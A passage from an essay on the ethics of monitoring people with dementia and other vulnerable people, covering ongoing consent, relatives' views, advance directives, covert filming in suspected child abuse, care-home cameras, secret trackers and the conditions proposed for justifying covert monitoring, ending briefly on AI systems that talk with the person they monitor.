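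5. A colleague suggests his ankle, where he would notice it less. The worker sits beside him, explains again in a soothing voice that it helps staff find him, and fastens it there once he has relaxed. He carries on with his plants.

The last step made the monitoring partly covert. The worker had talked to him about the bracelet minutes earlier, and he could have looked down and seen it. But the staff chose his ankle so that he would notice it less, and with his poor short-term memory he would probably soon forget the conversation. The two people involved were kind and wanted to end an upsetting scene, and nobody had decided to monitor him in secret.

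His calm afterwards is hard to interpret. He may have disliked having something on his wrist, in which case moving it to his ankle was a reasonable adjustment for comfort. Or he may have objected to being tracked, or to people telling him what to wear, in which case the staff got around his refusal. One test is whether they would be willing to point to the anklet the next morning and ask if he minds it. If they would rather not ask because he might object, they are relying on him not to notice.

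In *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care*, Liougas and Grigorovich call the move a workaround. They think his repeated refusal should have led the home to reconsider whether tracking suited him at all, and to look for alternatives. They say staff should have asked why he objected and tried to deal with the reason. If he still refused, staff should have respected that and reopened the decision with him and his daughter, because the home didn't need the bracelet to care for him.

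This conclusion is easy in his case because the bracelet did almost nothing for him. The home had left its call button inactive, and the software that might one day predict a decline in his health did not exist yet. The system couldn't have found him if he had got out of the building. It mainly saved staff a search when his tablets were due, and they could have started by looking near the plants. The same argument would not apply to a man who keeps walking into traffic.

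### Why consent to monitoring differs from consent to an operation

Liougas and Grigorovich observe that most care homes treat consent to tracking like consent to medical treatment, as a single decision that a relative usually makes. Suppose the father with the bruises agrees to a hip replacement and, in the same week, to a bed sensor. The two agreements soon differ, because the sensor keeps monitoring him after the operation is over.

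A hip replacement takes a couple of hours and can't be undone. A sensor runs every night for years, and the person being monitored can easily have it switched off on any evening, so there is much less reason to hold him to his original consent.

The surgeon can also tell him roughly how likely he is to walk without pain. Nobody can give him a similar estimate for the sensor, because trials of home sensors have not shown a clear benefit and some of its burdens appear only in use. LeadingAge's *Possibilities and Pitfalls of AI Monitoring Technologies* mentions older people who stopped sleeping in their recliners so that the system wouldn't send their families false alerts. Few people would foresee this when agreeing to a sensor. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) cites a study in which 60% of home monitoring users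 had concerns about privacy or security. Those concerns grew over a year of use, even though most users had accepted the system.

Unlike an operation, the monitoring he agreed to can also change later, because a manufacturer can update a sensor he already has to infer something new about him. In the Jenkins case, the home wanted the location data for researchers' algorithms as well as for finding residents. His daughter was enthusiastic about both uses, but Liougas and colleagues doubt that she had clearly separated his care from the research.

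Finally, he may forget that he agreed to a sensor and have nothing to remind him, whereas a man who forgets signing the form for his hip operation still has a scar and a working hip.

### Ongoing consent as a routine

Liougas and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly and treating signs of distress as a reason to ask again. Berridge (2022), in *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, similarly describes control over monitoring as a continuing power to decide what information others collect and who sees it.

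1. Before switching anything on, someone shows the resident the device, explains it in a sentence or two and asks. The record states what he agreed to and who will see the data.
2. People who know him write down how he says no. One man swears, while another goes quiet and leaves the room.
3. The first two weeks are a trial, and the monitoring stops at the end unless somebody renews it.
4. Staff ask again on fixed dates, and also after a software change, a new recipient of the data or any sign of distress.
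5. Any carer may pause the monitoring when he objects, but only a review may restart it.

The third step matters more than it may seem. A busy home will keep monitoring that continues by default, because nobody has found time to raise the matter. Having it stop by default means somebody has to think of a reason to continue.

This takes staff time, and a home's managers may resent that if they bought a tracking system to save time. But staff were already spending time finding Mr Jenkins's bracelet, putting it back on him and calming him down.

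### What counts as assent and what counts as refusal

Assent requires a positive sign from a person who has at least a rough idea of what is happening. Holding out an arm for a monitoring bracelet after an explanation is assent. Sitting still while someone fastens it is only weak evidence of assent, because people who live in care homes get used to staff handling them without asking.

A person can refuse by saying no, shaking their head, pushing the device away or putting the monitoring bracelet in a drawer every morning. They don't have to give a reason. People tend to blame a refusal on the illness, but they are much less likely to question the understanding of a resident who cheerfully holds out his arm.

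The reason for a refusal still affects what to do next. A resident may refuse a tracking band because it itches. Liougas and colleagues mention male residents who refused pink bracelets, and others who felt that wearing a tag marked them out. Staff can look for the reason by changing one thing at a time. If a man who refused a pink band happily wears a blue one, he probably objected to the pink. But if he doesn't know that the band tracks him, wearing it isn't assent to being tracked, and someone still has to decide about that on his behalf.

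Liougas and colleagues would respect persistent dissent but don't say how long it has to last. A refusal on one bad afternoon shouldn't end a useful arrangement. But staff shouldn't ask every morning until he gives in, since Liougas and Grigorovich warn that repeatedly asking someone who keeps refusing can become coercion. A workable rule might be that staff stop asking once he has refused on three separate days, to different members of staff and at times when he is usually relaxed, and ask again only if something changes, such as the device or his health.

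In the Jenkins case, the decision was left to the staff, who had the least authority. They didn't know whether to follow Jenkins's wishes or his daughter's, and one said they were beginning to feel bad about pushing him. It would be fairer to give each person the part of the decision they can make well. The care worker in the room can see his distress, so she could pause the monitoring. The daughter can say what her father used to care about, which may differ from what she wants for him now. The home shouldn't settle a disagreement alone, because it has paid for the system and wants the data.

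For the man who walks into traffic, a pause is safe only if somebody stays with him until a review, preferably the same day. If the reviewers decide that the danger outweighs his refusal, staff should tell him that they are overruling him and why, and keep looking for something he minds less.

### Relatives favour monitoring more than the people monitored

The evidence suggests that relatives often don't want what the person wants, and that they err in a consistent direction. This makes asking the daughter instead of Mr Jenkins matter more than it would if relatives generally agreed with the person.

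Berridge and Wetle interviewed 18 American women who lived alone and received Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people who need help to stay at home. The women's average age was 77, and none showed signs of dementia. For ten of the women, the researchers also interviewed an adult child separately. They described three kinds of monitoring and asked about each. The table shows how many of the mothers and children in these ten pairs were open to using each kind, now or later.

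| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking outside the home | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed, the child was in favour and the mother against. One mother compared sensors to having the Gestapo check on her, while her daughter predicted that her mother "wouldn't mind any of it". Three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but all three mothers strongly opposed it on privacy grounds.

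The mothers had concerns about monitoring that their children might not have guessed. Most worried that it could intrude on romantic relationships, and they wanted to choose whether to tell their children about these. One said she was in love and felt 35 again. Another worried that a camera would catch her taking food from the fridge that she wasn't supposed to eat.

All ten children thought their mothers wouldn't understand the technologies, but every mother could explain in her own words what each device collected and who would receive it. Seven of the children didn't think full understanding was important, and one said of the details, "the less, the better". Nine were confident they could persuade their mothers to agree. A parent in such a family may consent only because the child persuaded them.

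The study is small, most participants were white, and none of them was using the devices. But other evidence supports its finding. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (Mulvenna, Hutton and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2014 survey by the British care home company HC-One about visible cameras in its homes. In that survey, 87% of relatives supported the cameras, compared with 63% of staff and 47% of residents. Some relatives may have been thinking more about abuse by staff than about falls, so the gap may differ for a fall detector.

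Mulvenna and colleagues at Ulster University held two workshops in Northern Ireland on cameras that let families check on a relative with dementia. Among the participants, 91% thought a camera in the home of someone with dementia who lives alone was a good or very good idea. Home cameras were appropriate for people with dementia according to 92% of participants, and for older people generally according to 78%.

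These figures are weak evidence of what people with dementia want, because 22 of the 24 participants were carers and only two had dementia. The discussion also began with a film made to illustrate the idea, and the organisers did not ask specifically about consent. Some participants raised it anyway, and one said that filming in living rooms and bedrooms took away human rights. Another wanted a camera to monitor her mother's movements "as she won't wear a telecare bracelet". The daughter treated her mother's refusal of one device as a reason to install another that her mother couldn't take off.

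People with dementia differ on whether privacy comes first. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* reports interviews with 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany. Many in both groups thought a GPS bracelet could help someone go out alone, but some people with dementia would accept less safety to keep their privacy, while some carers would restrict privacy to guarantee safety. One interviewee, Mr. Schwarz, who also objected to cameras, expected that a man would be told off if his bracelet showed he had gone to the lake again.

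Relatives can misjudge more than a person's wish for privacy. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers, in which carers underestimated how much the person cared about each of five values, including safety. So a daughter who is sure her father cares only about his independence may also be wrong.

A relative's enthusiasm for a sensor is therefore weak evidence that the person would want it. A relative's doubts are probably more informative, because relatives usually lean the other way. One child in Berridge and Wetle's study said "My mother would hate that, and I would love it". Her prediction about her mother deserves more weight than her own preference. Her preference still counts, because families have to live with the worry, but she should tell her mother that the sensor would be for her own peace of mind.

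### Let's Talk Tech and the value of asking early

Families could avoid much of this guessing by asking while the person can still give a considered answer. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* found that many participants with dementia did not want the devices yet but could imagine using them if their illness got worse, which gives some reason to think people would cooperate.

*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes Let's Talk Tech, a web tool for this conversation. A person with mild Alzheimer's disease and the relative or friend who supports them work through it together, without a professional. It covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and companion robots that use AI. The tool explains what each technology does, sets out its main benefits and risks, and prompts the pair to talk about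 how they feel about it. The person with Alzheimer's then records a yes, a no or a yes with conditions.

Two features make the answers more useful than a signature on a form. The tool offers alternatives to each technology, so refusing one doesn't sound like refusing help. It also includes questions about conditions, such as being able to pause a device for privacy or getting reminders of what it collects. At the end, the pair receive a summary they can change later.

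In a pilot study, 29 of the 33 enrolled pairs, each made up of a person with Alzheimer's and a supporter, completed the advance planning tool. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that the supporters afterwards knew more about the person's preferences, felt better prepared to make decisions and understood all four kinds of technology better. The people with Alzheimer's understood two of the four better. *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) also reports that many of the gains were larger for the supporters.

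This evidence is encouraging but early. The pilot had no comparison group, and understanding was partly self-reported. All but one of the pairs were couples, so the pilot barely tested the tool on parents and their adult children, between whom Berridge and Wetle found a marked difference. The registry entry *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* lists a randomised trial as recruiting. The trial will compare 60 pairs who use the tool with 60 who don't, and will measure, among other things, whether supporters intend to honour the person's preferences. Its last survey is at three months, so it can't show whether supporters do so years later, when the person has forgotten the conversation and someone is trying to sell the supporter a camera.

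The summary works as an advance statement, a record of what someone wants in case they later can't say. In England it is only one factor in a best-interests decision, because the Mental Capacity Act makes advance decisions binding only when they refuse medical treatment, and a bed sensor isn't medical treatment. Mulvenna and colleagues suggest that people could also set out their limits on cameras in a living will. The statement would be most useful if it were specific. "A sensor in the hall is fine, no camera anywhere, and my son is not to have the login" could settle several arguments that "I don't mind technology" would not.

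### Agreeing while well to monitoring when ill

Some people want to go further and tell others to ignore their later objections. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a self-binding directive lets someone agree in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future mental health crisis, and she can't revoke it during such a crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives.

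Most of the thinking about advance permission to override a later refusal concerns bipolar disorder. In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (2015), Gergel and Owen argue that someone who knows that mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may rationally prefer that people she trusts step in, even by force.

Of 565 people with bipolar disorder who gave their reasons in an online survey, 82% supported self-binding directives, 12% rejected them and 7% were undecided (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Most supporters (89%) said that illness distorts their thinking, and one wrote that "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Among those who rejected the directives, 40% said that their thinking when ill was still valid, and about half raised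 practical problems with writing or using one.

The true level of support may be lower, because the response rate was under 6% and the question began with the statement that some people think such statements are a good idea. But about a third of the respondents had been in hospital against their will, so many of them knew what they were endorsing. The survey is a good argument for offering these directives to people who want them, but it doesn't justify imposing one on the 12%.

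None of the respondents was asked about monitoring, but the idea applies to it fairly easily. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder knows that her manic episodes begin with several nights of almost no sleep. While well, she agrees that her watch will alert her sister after three such nights, and that her sister may keep the alerts on even if the woman later demands that they stop. This imposes much less on her than forced treatment would.

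It can be difficult to decide when the agreement applies. Gergel and colleagues say the main worry about self-binding directives is how to be sure that the person's capacity really is impaired when others step in early. Three nights of little sleep might mean mania, a new baby or a deadline. An alert from the watch can't show whether she has capacity, so it shouldn't be enough to let her sister overrule her. It should prompt her sister to visit and a clinician to assess her. Until someone has found that she can't make the decision, her demand to switch the alerts off should be respected.

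### When the later self objects

Dementia is a harder case. Suppose the father, newly diagnosed at 79, writes that he wants a location tag once he starts getting lost, "even if I complain about it". At 84 he gets lost twice in a month. When his daughter gives him the tag, he throws it across the kitchen. He does it again the next day, and by Friday he is in tears.

One reason to follow the note is that he wrote it when he understood his situation, and he foresaw this objection. Another is that if his daughter can ignore it, nobody can make plans that will still hold once they no longer understand their situation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar view in *Life's Dominion* (1993), arguing that a person with capacity can judge what his life as a whole should be like. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient now has interests of his own, and that nobody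 signing such a document knows what dementia will be like for them.

The comparison with bipolar disorder supports Dresser. The woman with the watch has been manic before, so she knows what she is agreeing to. When her episode ends, she can thank her sister or cancel the agreement. The father has never had advanced dementia and would not recover from it, so he will never be able to review how his instructions worked out. His daughter would also have to force a tag on him every day for years, while the woman's sister has to resist her for only a few weeks.

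His note still gives his daughter good reason to try a tag in his shoe or on his keys, with an explanation, before she gives up, because it shows that he didn't think trackers were degrading. It should also settle what to do when his behaviour is ambiguous, such as when he fiddles with the tag but leaves it on. It should count for much less if the tag has him in tears every morning, unless the danger is grave and nothing else will keep him safe. When he wrote that she should ignore complaints, he was probably imagining some grumbling.

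### Whether someone can consent to not being told

He might instead have written at 79, "When I can't follow it any more, put a sensor in my room, and don't keep telling me about it. It will only frighten me." Five years later his daughter fits the sensor and says nothing. He doesn't know it is there, which would normally make the monitoring covert.

The case for respecting the father's wish is that he made the decision himself, so a daughter who insisted on telling him would also be overruling him. Benn objected to falsifying someone's beliefs for reasons that are not that person's own, but here both the reasons and the instruction came from the father. People may choose not to know things about themselves, as patients do when they ask a doctor not to tell them how long they have left. If he forgets each explanation within the hour, telling him the truth could frighten him again every day,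 even though he had expressly asked not to be told.

But the father's permission also removes the usual way of withdrawing it, because he can't change his mind about a sensor he doesn't know exists. Even someone under a self-binding directive knows that staff are treating her, so she can protest, call a lawyer or complain afterwards. The father can't do any of this, and he can't notice if the monitoring goes beyond what he agreed to, perhaps because his son now has the login or the manufacturer has added software that listens for low mood. By 84 he may also be a different sort of patient from the one he imagined, one who would find the sensor reassuring if someone told him about it.

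The second argument is stronger against a general permission than against a narrow one. "Do whatever you think best and don't tell me" gives his daughter unlimited power that nobody can check. A note that names the sensor, the room and the people who may see the data is much easier to defend, especially if someone outside the family keeps a copy and confirms every few months that the arrangement still matches it. The note should also specify when silence may begin, because the reason he gave for silence doesn't apply while he can still follow an explanation and take it calmly.

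Even a careful note of this kind gives his daughter better grounds for staying silent about the monitoring than for lying about it. One evening he may point at the box on the wall and ask whether somebody is watching him. At 79 he asked her not to keep bringing it up, but now he has brought it up himself. She could answer, "It's a sensor, Dad. It tells me if you've fallen", and see how he reacts.

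## Cases in which secret monitoring has been defended

Few families have a note like the father's, asking them to monitor him and keep quiet about it. People who hide a camera or a tracker without such permission usually argue that telling the person could warn an abuser, frighten someone who can't follow the explanation, or delay help for a man lying in the snow. The argument about warning an abuser has the best evidence, most of it from secret filming in two English hospitals.

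### Babies filmed in hospital

Between 1986 and 1994, doctors in London and Stoke-on-Trent used hidden cameras to film 39 young children in hospital with their parents. Most were babies whose parents had repeatedly reported that the child stopped breathing or turned blue. The doctors suspected that a parent was causing the episodes.

*Covert Video Recordings of Life-threatening Child Abuse* (Southall, Plunkett and colleagues, 1997) reports that covert filming showed abuse in 33 of 39 cases. In 30 of these, an adult deliberately suffocated the child, usually with a hand, and criminal courts later convicted those responsible. In another case, a mother tried to poison her child with disinfectant. The children had 41 siblings, 12 of whom had already died suddenly. After the filming, four parents admitted suffocating eight of those 12.

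Suspicion of abuse usually arose when professionals combined what each of them knew, such as earlier deaths in the family, unexplained injuries or a recording of the child's oxygen levels that suggested suffocation. In 37 cases, professionals at a meeting chaired by social services agreed that secret filming was the only way to confirm or rule out abuse and protect the child in the long term. For one other child, the agencies agreed by telephone because the danger seemed immediate.

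Staff truthfully told the parents that machines would record the child's breathing and heartbeat, but did not mention the four cameras or the microphone in the ceiling. In Stoke, two observers watched from a nearby office and could page a nurse on the ward. If she didn't reach the room within 10 seconds, they went in themselves. The team let a suffocation continue for up to 25 seconds so that the recording would be strong enough evidence for court. Their earlier recordings had shown no signs of oxygen shortage in the brain before 60 seconds. The filming lasted a median of 29 hours.

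This may be the strongest case for secrecy, because the children were at risk of death and only three were old enough to say what had happened. A parent who knew about the cameras could have waited until she got home to attack the child. The main alternative to secrecy was to separate parent and child and see whether the attacks stopped. Southall and colleagues tried this with three other children, and expert witnesses then argued that the children had suddenly grown out of the problem.

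### Whether staff should have waited for an attack

The philosopher Evans (1995), in *The investigation of life-threatening child abuse and Munchausen syndrome by proxy*, objected that the doctors had created the opportunity for the attack. (Munchausen syndrome by proxy was the usual name for making a child ill, or pretending the child is ill, to get medical attention.) In an earlier paper, the team had said that parents were more likely to smother a child after close nursing had stopped them from producing "symptoms" for a while. Evans also pointed out that staff sometimes kept filming after an assault because the first recording wasn't conclusive enough evidence.

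Southall and colleagues reply that the abuse would have happened anyway, and given the children's histories they are probably right. But this doesn't fully answer Evans, because a nurse who watches an assault begin has duties that she wouldn't have if it happened elsewhere. One mother broke her baby's arm while the observers were watching. The team then told observers to step in sooner if they expected such violence.

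In *Covert video surveillance and the principle of double effect*, Shinebourne (1996), one of the doctors involved, defended the filming on the principle that an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the effect is foreseen but not intended and the good at stake is large enough. But the cameras were there to record an attack, so the attack looks more like the means than a side effect. A defender can answer that the doctors would have been glad if no attack had occurred.

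Although the cameras were good at proving guilt, a week of footage without abuse would have been poor evidence of innocence. In one of the six cases where the cameras showed no abuse, a court later found that the mother had killed her three previous babies. In another, the mother admitted two years later that she had caused the attacks by suffocation.

Evans also thought that detecting crime was a job for the police and that an independent ethics committee should have reviewed the programme. Southall and colleagues say that the London hospital's committee had approved the original research, and that the committee in Stoke agreed the work was no longer research. The Department of Health recommended the Stoke protocol to other hospitals, according to *Covert video surveillance*, an assessment published in 1996. Evans's view of who should do the filming has since prevailed. RCEMLearning's *Covert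 Video Surveillance*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, says that only the police should film covertly, and only when nothing else can resolve the concern.

In *Covert Video Surveillance of Parents Suspected of Child Abuse*, Bauer (2004) describes open alternatives to covert video for American hospitals. In one, staff tell the parents that video is part of the child's care and that child protection services will be notified if they take the child away. This probably keeps the child safe on the ward, but Bauer accepts that it provides very little proof of abuse, so the child may go home to the same parent.

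Bauer also mentions British mothers whose convictions for killing their babies were overturned. Their prosecutions had relied on theories about this kind of abuse. These cases show how easily experts can be wrong about a parent, which is a reason not to film families on weak suspicion. They also support using the cameras, because a recording of a hand over a baby's mouth depends much less on theory.

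His most damaging point is that, if the cameras showed no abuse, the British protocol didn't require the hospital to destroy the tapes or tell the family about them. An innocent mother might never have learned that strangers had watched her for two days.

### Hidden cameras in care homes

The babies' parents were the suspects, and the babies were too young to be asked about cameras, but a care home resident usually has a view and can be asked for it. If her son suspects that a carer is hitting her, a camera meant to catch the carer also records the resident undressing, crying and using the commode.

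The Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's care regulator, tells families to raise concerns first with the home, with the council if it pays for the care, or with CQC itself. It says they should use recording equipment only with the permission of the person receiving care, and warns that not objecting isn't the same as agreeing. If the person can't decide, the family must be sure that recording is in that person's best interests. CQC can't authorise a hidden camera in a bedroom, and it warns families that staff or visitors might take legal action.

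CQC's guidance for care providers, *Using surveillance in your care service*, says covert surveillance is likely to be appropriate only in rare circumstances, for a pressing reason and a short time, such as when investigating a specific incident or allegation. A home that hides cameras just in case they record a problem would not meet that description.

Some American states have gone further and passed laws. NCEA (2020), a factsheet from the National Center on Elder Abuse, lists nine states whose laws let residents have cameras in their rooms if they and any roommate consent. It omits North Dakota, although North Dakota HHS's *Notice of Right to Place and Use an Electronic Monitoring Device* gives August 2019 as the start date of that state's law. Rhode Island's law took effect on 30 January 2025, according to Hall Render's *Rhode Island Law Update* (2025).

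These laws mostly favour open cameras. Illinois requires that the camera be visible to anyone entering the room and that a notice be posted outside, while Kansas and Louisiana require signs at the resident's room, according to Credenza Health's *Which States Allow Cameras in Nursing Homes?*. A visible camera may well deter a carer from being rough in the bedroom. It is less useful for finding out who caused last week's bruises, because a carer who knows where the camera is can avoid hurting the resident in front of it.

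Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities* normally requires that a care home receive a signed form before a camera goes in. But a resident or her representative can use a camera for up to 14 days without telling the home if they reasonably fear that it will retaliate. They must promptly send the form to the state's ombudsman for long-term care and promptly report any suspected abuse that the camera picks up. The statute allows the same delay when the home hasn't answered a written complaint in time, or when the family has already reported its concerns to the police or the state.

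None of this permits keeping the monitoring secret from the resident. Even if a medical professional has found that she can't understand what the monitoring involves, her representative must ask her whether she wants it. He must explain what the device is, who may see the recordings and that she can refuse. If she refuses, in words or otherwise, he can't consent for her.

Every home must also have a sign at its entrances warning that "electronic monitoring devices, including security cameras and audio devices, may be present". A carer who has read the sign knows that some rooms may have cameras but not which ones. Hidden cameras therefore remain largely effective at catching him, and he is misled less than he would be without a sign.

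### Asking the resident in private

The Minnesota rule suggests an approach for families elsewhere. On a day when the carer he suspects isn't working, the son can take his mother into the garden or home for lunch, and ask her what happened to her arm and whether she would like a camera in her room. If she agrees, the monitoring is hidden from the staff but not from her, and most of the objections to secretly watching a vulnerable person no longer apply.

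A woman with dementia who is asked about a hidden camera might tell the carer about it that evening. This would spoil the evidence, and it might put her in danger if he is violent. The risk is a reason to choose the moment to ask carefully, perhaps just before the camera goes in, and to have somewhere else for her to stay. It would justify not asking her at all only if there were good grounds to expect both that she would tell him and that he would hurt her for it.

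She may also refuse because she is afraid of the carer, in which case her son should ask again when she feels safer. Or she may hate the idea of her son watching a stranger wash her. Levy, Kilgour and Berridge warn that cameras meant to detect abuse can create new privacy problems for residents, roommates and care workers. Minnesota lets residents have the camera off during dressing and bathing, and the Code of Virginia also allows conditions. But a carer is alone with her and handling her body at those times, so turning the camera off makes abuse harder to detect. If she is able to weigh her privacy against that risk, the decision should be hers.

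At home, the suspected abuser may be the relative who gets the alerts. If an audio monitor picks up a daughter shouting at her father and notifies only her, the alert does not protect him. Here too, someone can ask him while she is out. Whoever sets up such a system should arrange for a person outside the household to receive signs of abuse, and should tell everyone in the household about this at the start.

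### Trackers that carers keep quiet about

Secrecy towards the person being monitored is much harder to defend, but families do practise it. For *Electronic tracking for people with dementia* (White and Montgomery, 2014), the researchers interviewed ten carers who were using GPS to locate a relative, and they looked more closely at covert use after it came up. *Tracking Vulnerable People* (Bantry White, 2017), a talk by White, places the carers' decisions on a continuum from covert use through persuasion and consultation to partnership.

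The carers used tracking mainly to keep the person physically safe, and put that person's privacy, independence and sense of identity second. The carers' own needs, their tolerance for risk and the history of the relationship also influenced what they did. A carer with these priorities can easily end up hiding the tracker, because asking seems dangerous when the person might refuse.

Carers have a good argument for secret tracking. A husband who can't track his wife may lock the front door instead, and a secret tag in her coat would leave her much freer. The tag may also help him sleep, which would probably let him keep caring for her longer. One carer in *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia*, a small feasibility study, called the tracker "a big weight off my mind", having previously gone out in the car to look for the person.

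The argument for secret monitoring depends on how likely the person is to come to harm. Bantry White compared the carers' fears with police missing-person reports, which involved only about 0.5% of people with dementia in one British region. That figure may be too low because the records were incomplete or because families had already stopped many people from going out alone. It may also be that walking alone is not very dangerous most of the time. Whichever is true, a general fear of wandering is weak grounds for a hidden tag, but the grounds are stronger if the person has twice walked onto a dual carriageway.

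The defence also assumes that telling the person would end the monitoring, which is sometimes true. One man in the feasibility study declined a tracker from social services because he thought it an unnecessary intrusion, and many people in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* firmly rejected permanent tracking. But three people in the feasibility study were worried at first about feeling watched or being reminded of their condition, and one of them later found the tracker reassuring. In *Sometimes it feels like thinking in syrup*, people with young-onset dementia wanted GPS tracking and were willing to give up privacy to avoid the humiliation of getting lost. They couldn't see why the choice wasn't theirs. A carer who expects a refusal may therefore be wrong, and can't know without asking.

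*Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia* (Strobl, Sakowsky and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 17 members of the German public who heard from experts and discussed such tracking for 16 hours. The larger group saw trackers mainly as a way for people to move around safely on their own. In their joint recommendations, however, the participants supported tracking only if it was completely voluntary, and they warned against indirect pressure, such as a care home admitting only people who agree to it. The sample wasn't typical, since seven of the 17 worked in medicine or care or were training to. Still, the findings suggest that people who like trackers can reject hidden ones.

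Devices introduced openly can also later be used in secret. In *Dementia Ambient Care*, Hopper, Joyce and colleagues tested home sensors with two people with dementia, with consent from them and their carers. The carers wanted to use the cameras to watch the person they cared for, which was against the project's ethical guidelines. The researchers note that carers often don't realise this raises an ethical problem.

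### Comforting lies

Carers who hide a sensor to avoid distress can point out that lying to people with dementia is already common. In *Lying to people with dementia* (2006), the psychologist Ian James and colleagues surveyed care staff, and nearly all said they had lied in this way. If a woman asks when her mother is coming to fetch her, telling her that her mother died in 1974 may make her grieve as if for the first time, and she may ask again in an hour.

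Critics think deceiving people with dementia damages them even when it calms them. Tom Kitwood, in *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997), listed "treachery" (deception used to distract or manipulate someone) among the habits of care that wear away a person's sense of self. Published guidance allows deception within limits. James and colleagues proposed that staff should lie only in the resident's best interests and after assessing her capacity, and that they should record the lie and all tell the same one. The Mental Health Foundation's *What is truth?* (2016) advises carers to start as close to the truth as they can and move away from it only to avoid unnecessary distress. Carers can often find something true to say. For example, a woman who wants her mother may be frightened or lonely, and a carer can respond to that.

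Even if it is acceptable to tell a woman a kind lie about her dead mother, it doesn't follow that it is acceptable to hide a sensor from her out of kindness. She raised the subject of her mother and was already upset, so the lie relieves distress she already feels. A hidden sensor prevents distress that somebody has predicted, and it also gives the carer something he wants. She can also doubt the lie and ask someone else about it, but she can't question a sensor that nobody mentions.

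The comparison with lying works best for a woman who becomes terrified whenever anyone mentions a sensor, can't retain an explanation, and would be in real danger without the sensor. Telling her about it every day would be like telling her every day that her mother is dead. The guidance on lying would still require an assessment, a written record and an attempt at something closer to the truth, such as "this helps us know you're all right". The staff who moved Mr Jenkins's bracelet to his ankle had explained it to him, but nobody had made or recorded a decision to bypass his refusal.

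### When there is no time to ask

Suppose a man with dementia left home at dusk in January and isn't answering his phone. Hardly anyone would object if the police asked the phone company to locate it without his permission.

This defence supports acting without asking, which is different from acting in secret. The police aren't hiding anything from him. Once they find him they will tell him how they did it, as he would probably expect. Even in an emergency there is often time for a second opinion, as when the agencies agreed over the telephone to film a child.

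In some emergencies, an AI system has less need for secrecy because it can give notice quickly. If a sensor in a father's bedroom detects a fall, the system can take two seconds to announce through a speaker that it is about to switch on a camera. The father may be unconscious and unable to answer, but if he has only dropped a drawer, he can say so before anyone sees him undressed.

Most emergencies of this kind are also predictable. A daughter who worries that her father will get lost can ask him in advance whether she may look up his phone's location if he is ever missing after dark. If she has had two years to ask and hasn't, she is partly responsible for having no time to ask once he is missing.

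### The conditions that defenders propose

Most people who have defended secret monitoring in some cases have also set limits on it. Their protocols, laws and guidance together contain six conditions.

1. The risk is serious and specific. The doctors had a particular child and a particular suspicion, and CQC gives a specific allegation as its example.
2. Someone has asked the person, or has evidence that asking would be dangerous.
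3. No open measure would do the job. Bauer notes that American police who want to film covertly must explain why less intrusive surveillance has failed.
4. Someone other than the watcher decides. For the police this is a court, and for the hospital it was the meeting that social services chaired.
5. The monitoring has an end date.
6. The person learns about it afterwards. This is the condition that the British hospital protocol lacked.

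Three invented cases show how demanding these conditions are. In the first, a resident of a Minnesota care home has finger-shaped bruises after one carer's night shifts. Her son asks her in the garden if she would like a camera, and she agrees. He hides one for ten days and sends the consent form to the ombudsman. In the second, a husband sews a GPS tag into the coat of his wife, who has dementia. She got lost once last spring, and she cried when he mentioned a tracker. The third is the case of the man missing in January.

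| Condition | Camera in the resident's room | Tag in the wife's coat | Locating the missing man's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and specific risk | Yes, the bruises follow one carer's shifts | Weak, since she has got lost once | Yes, he could die of cold tonight |
| Asking tried or shown to be dangerous | Yes, she agreed, and asking the carer would warn him | Barely, he raised it once | Yes, he isn't answering |
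| No open alternative | Yes for proof, no for her immediate safety | No, he hasn't tried walking with her or telling the neighbours | Yes, searching on foot is too slow |
| Someone else decides | Partly, the ombudsman knows but the son decides | No | Yes, the police |
| End date | Yes, ten days | No | Yes, when they find him |
| Told afterwards | Yes, the home and the carer | No, he plans never to tell her | Yes, that night |

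The camera meets the conditions, with a reservation about the third. The son could keep his mother safe tonight by taking her home or insisting on a different carer. He needs the camera to prove who did it, so that the carer doesn't do the same to the woman next door. The same was true of the babies, whom a hospital could have protected for a while by keeping their parents away.

The tag hidden in the wife's coat fails nearly all the conditions. The case for it would be stronger if she had twice walked onto a dual carriageway, had panicked for hours each time different people gently raised the subject, and every alternative that didn't involve secrecy had been tried and had failed. A nurse and a social worker could then make the decision with her husband. The last two conditions would still be a problem, because her dementia has no end date and telling her afterwards would cause the panic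 that the secrecy was meant to prevent. Regular reviews could replace an end date, and an independent person who knows about the tag could speak for her. Judges in covert medication cases relied on similar substitutes. These safeguards make a hidden tag less dangerous, but they don't give her a chance to object to it.

Locating a missing man's phone is easy to defend, because the police stop once they have found him and have no reason to conceal the search. If his daughter leaves location sharing on after he is safe at home and doesn't tell him, she is now monitoring him covertly, and the emergency no longer excuses it.

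## AI systems that talk with the person they monitor

An AI system that talks can explain the monitoring to the person and ask whether they mind, which a GPS tag can't do. It can explain and ask again the next day if they have forgotten. It can also ask how they slept before anyone infers this from a mattress sensor. But people say things in a friendly chat that a tag couldn't detect, and they may not realise that someone else will hear about it.

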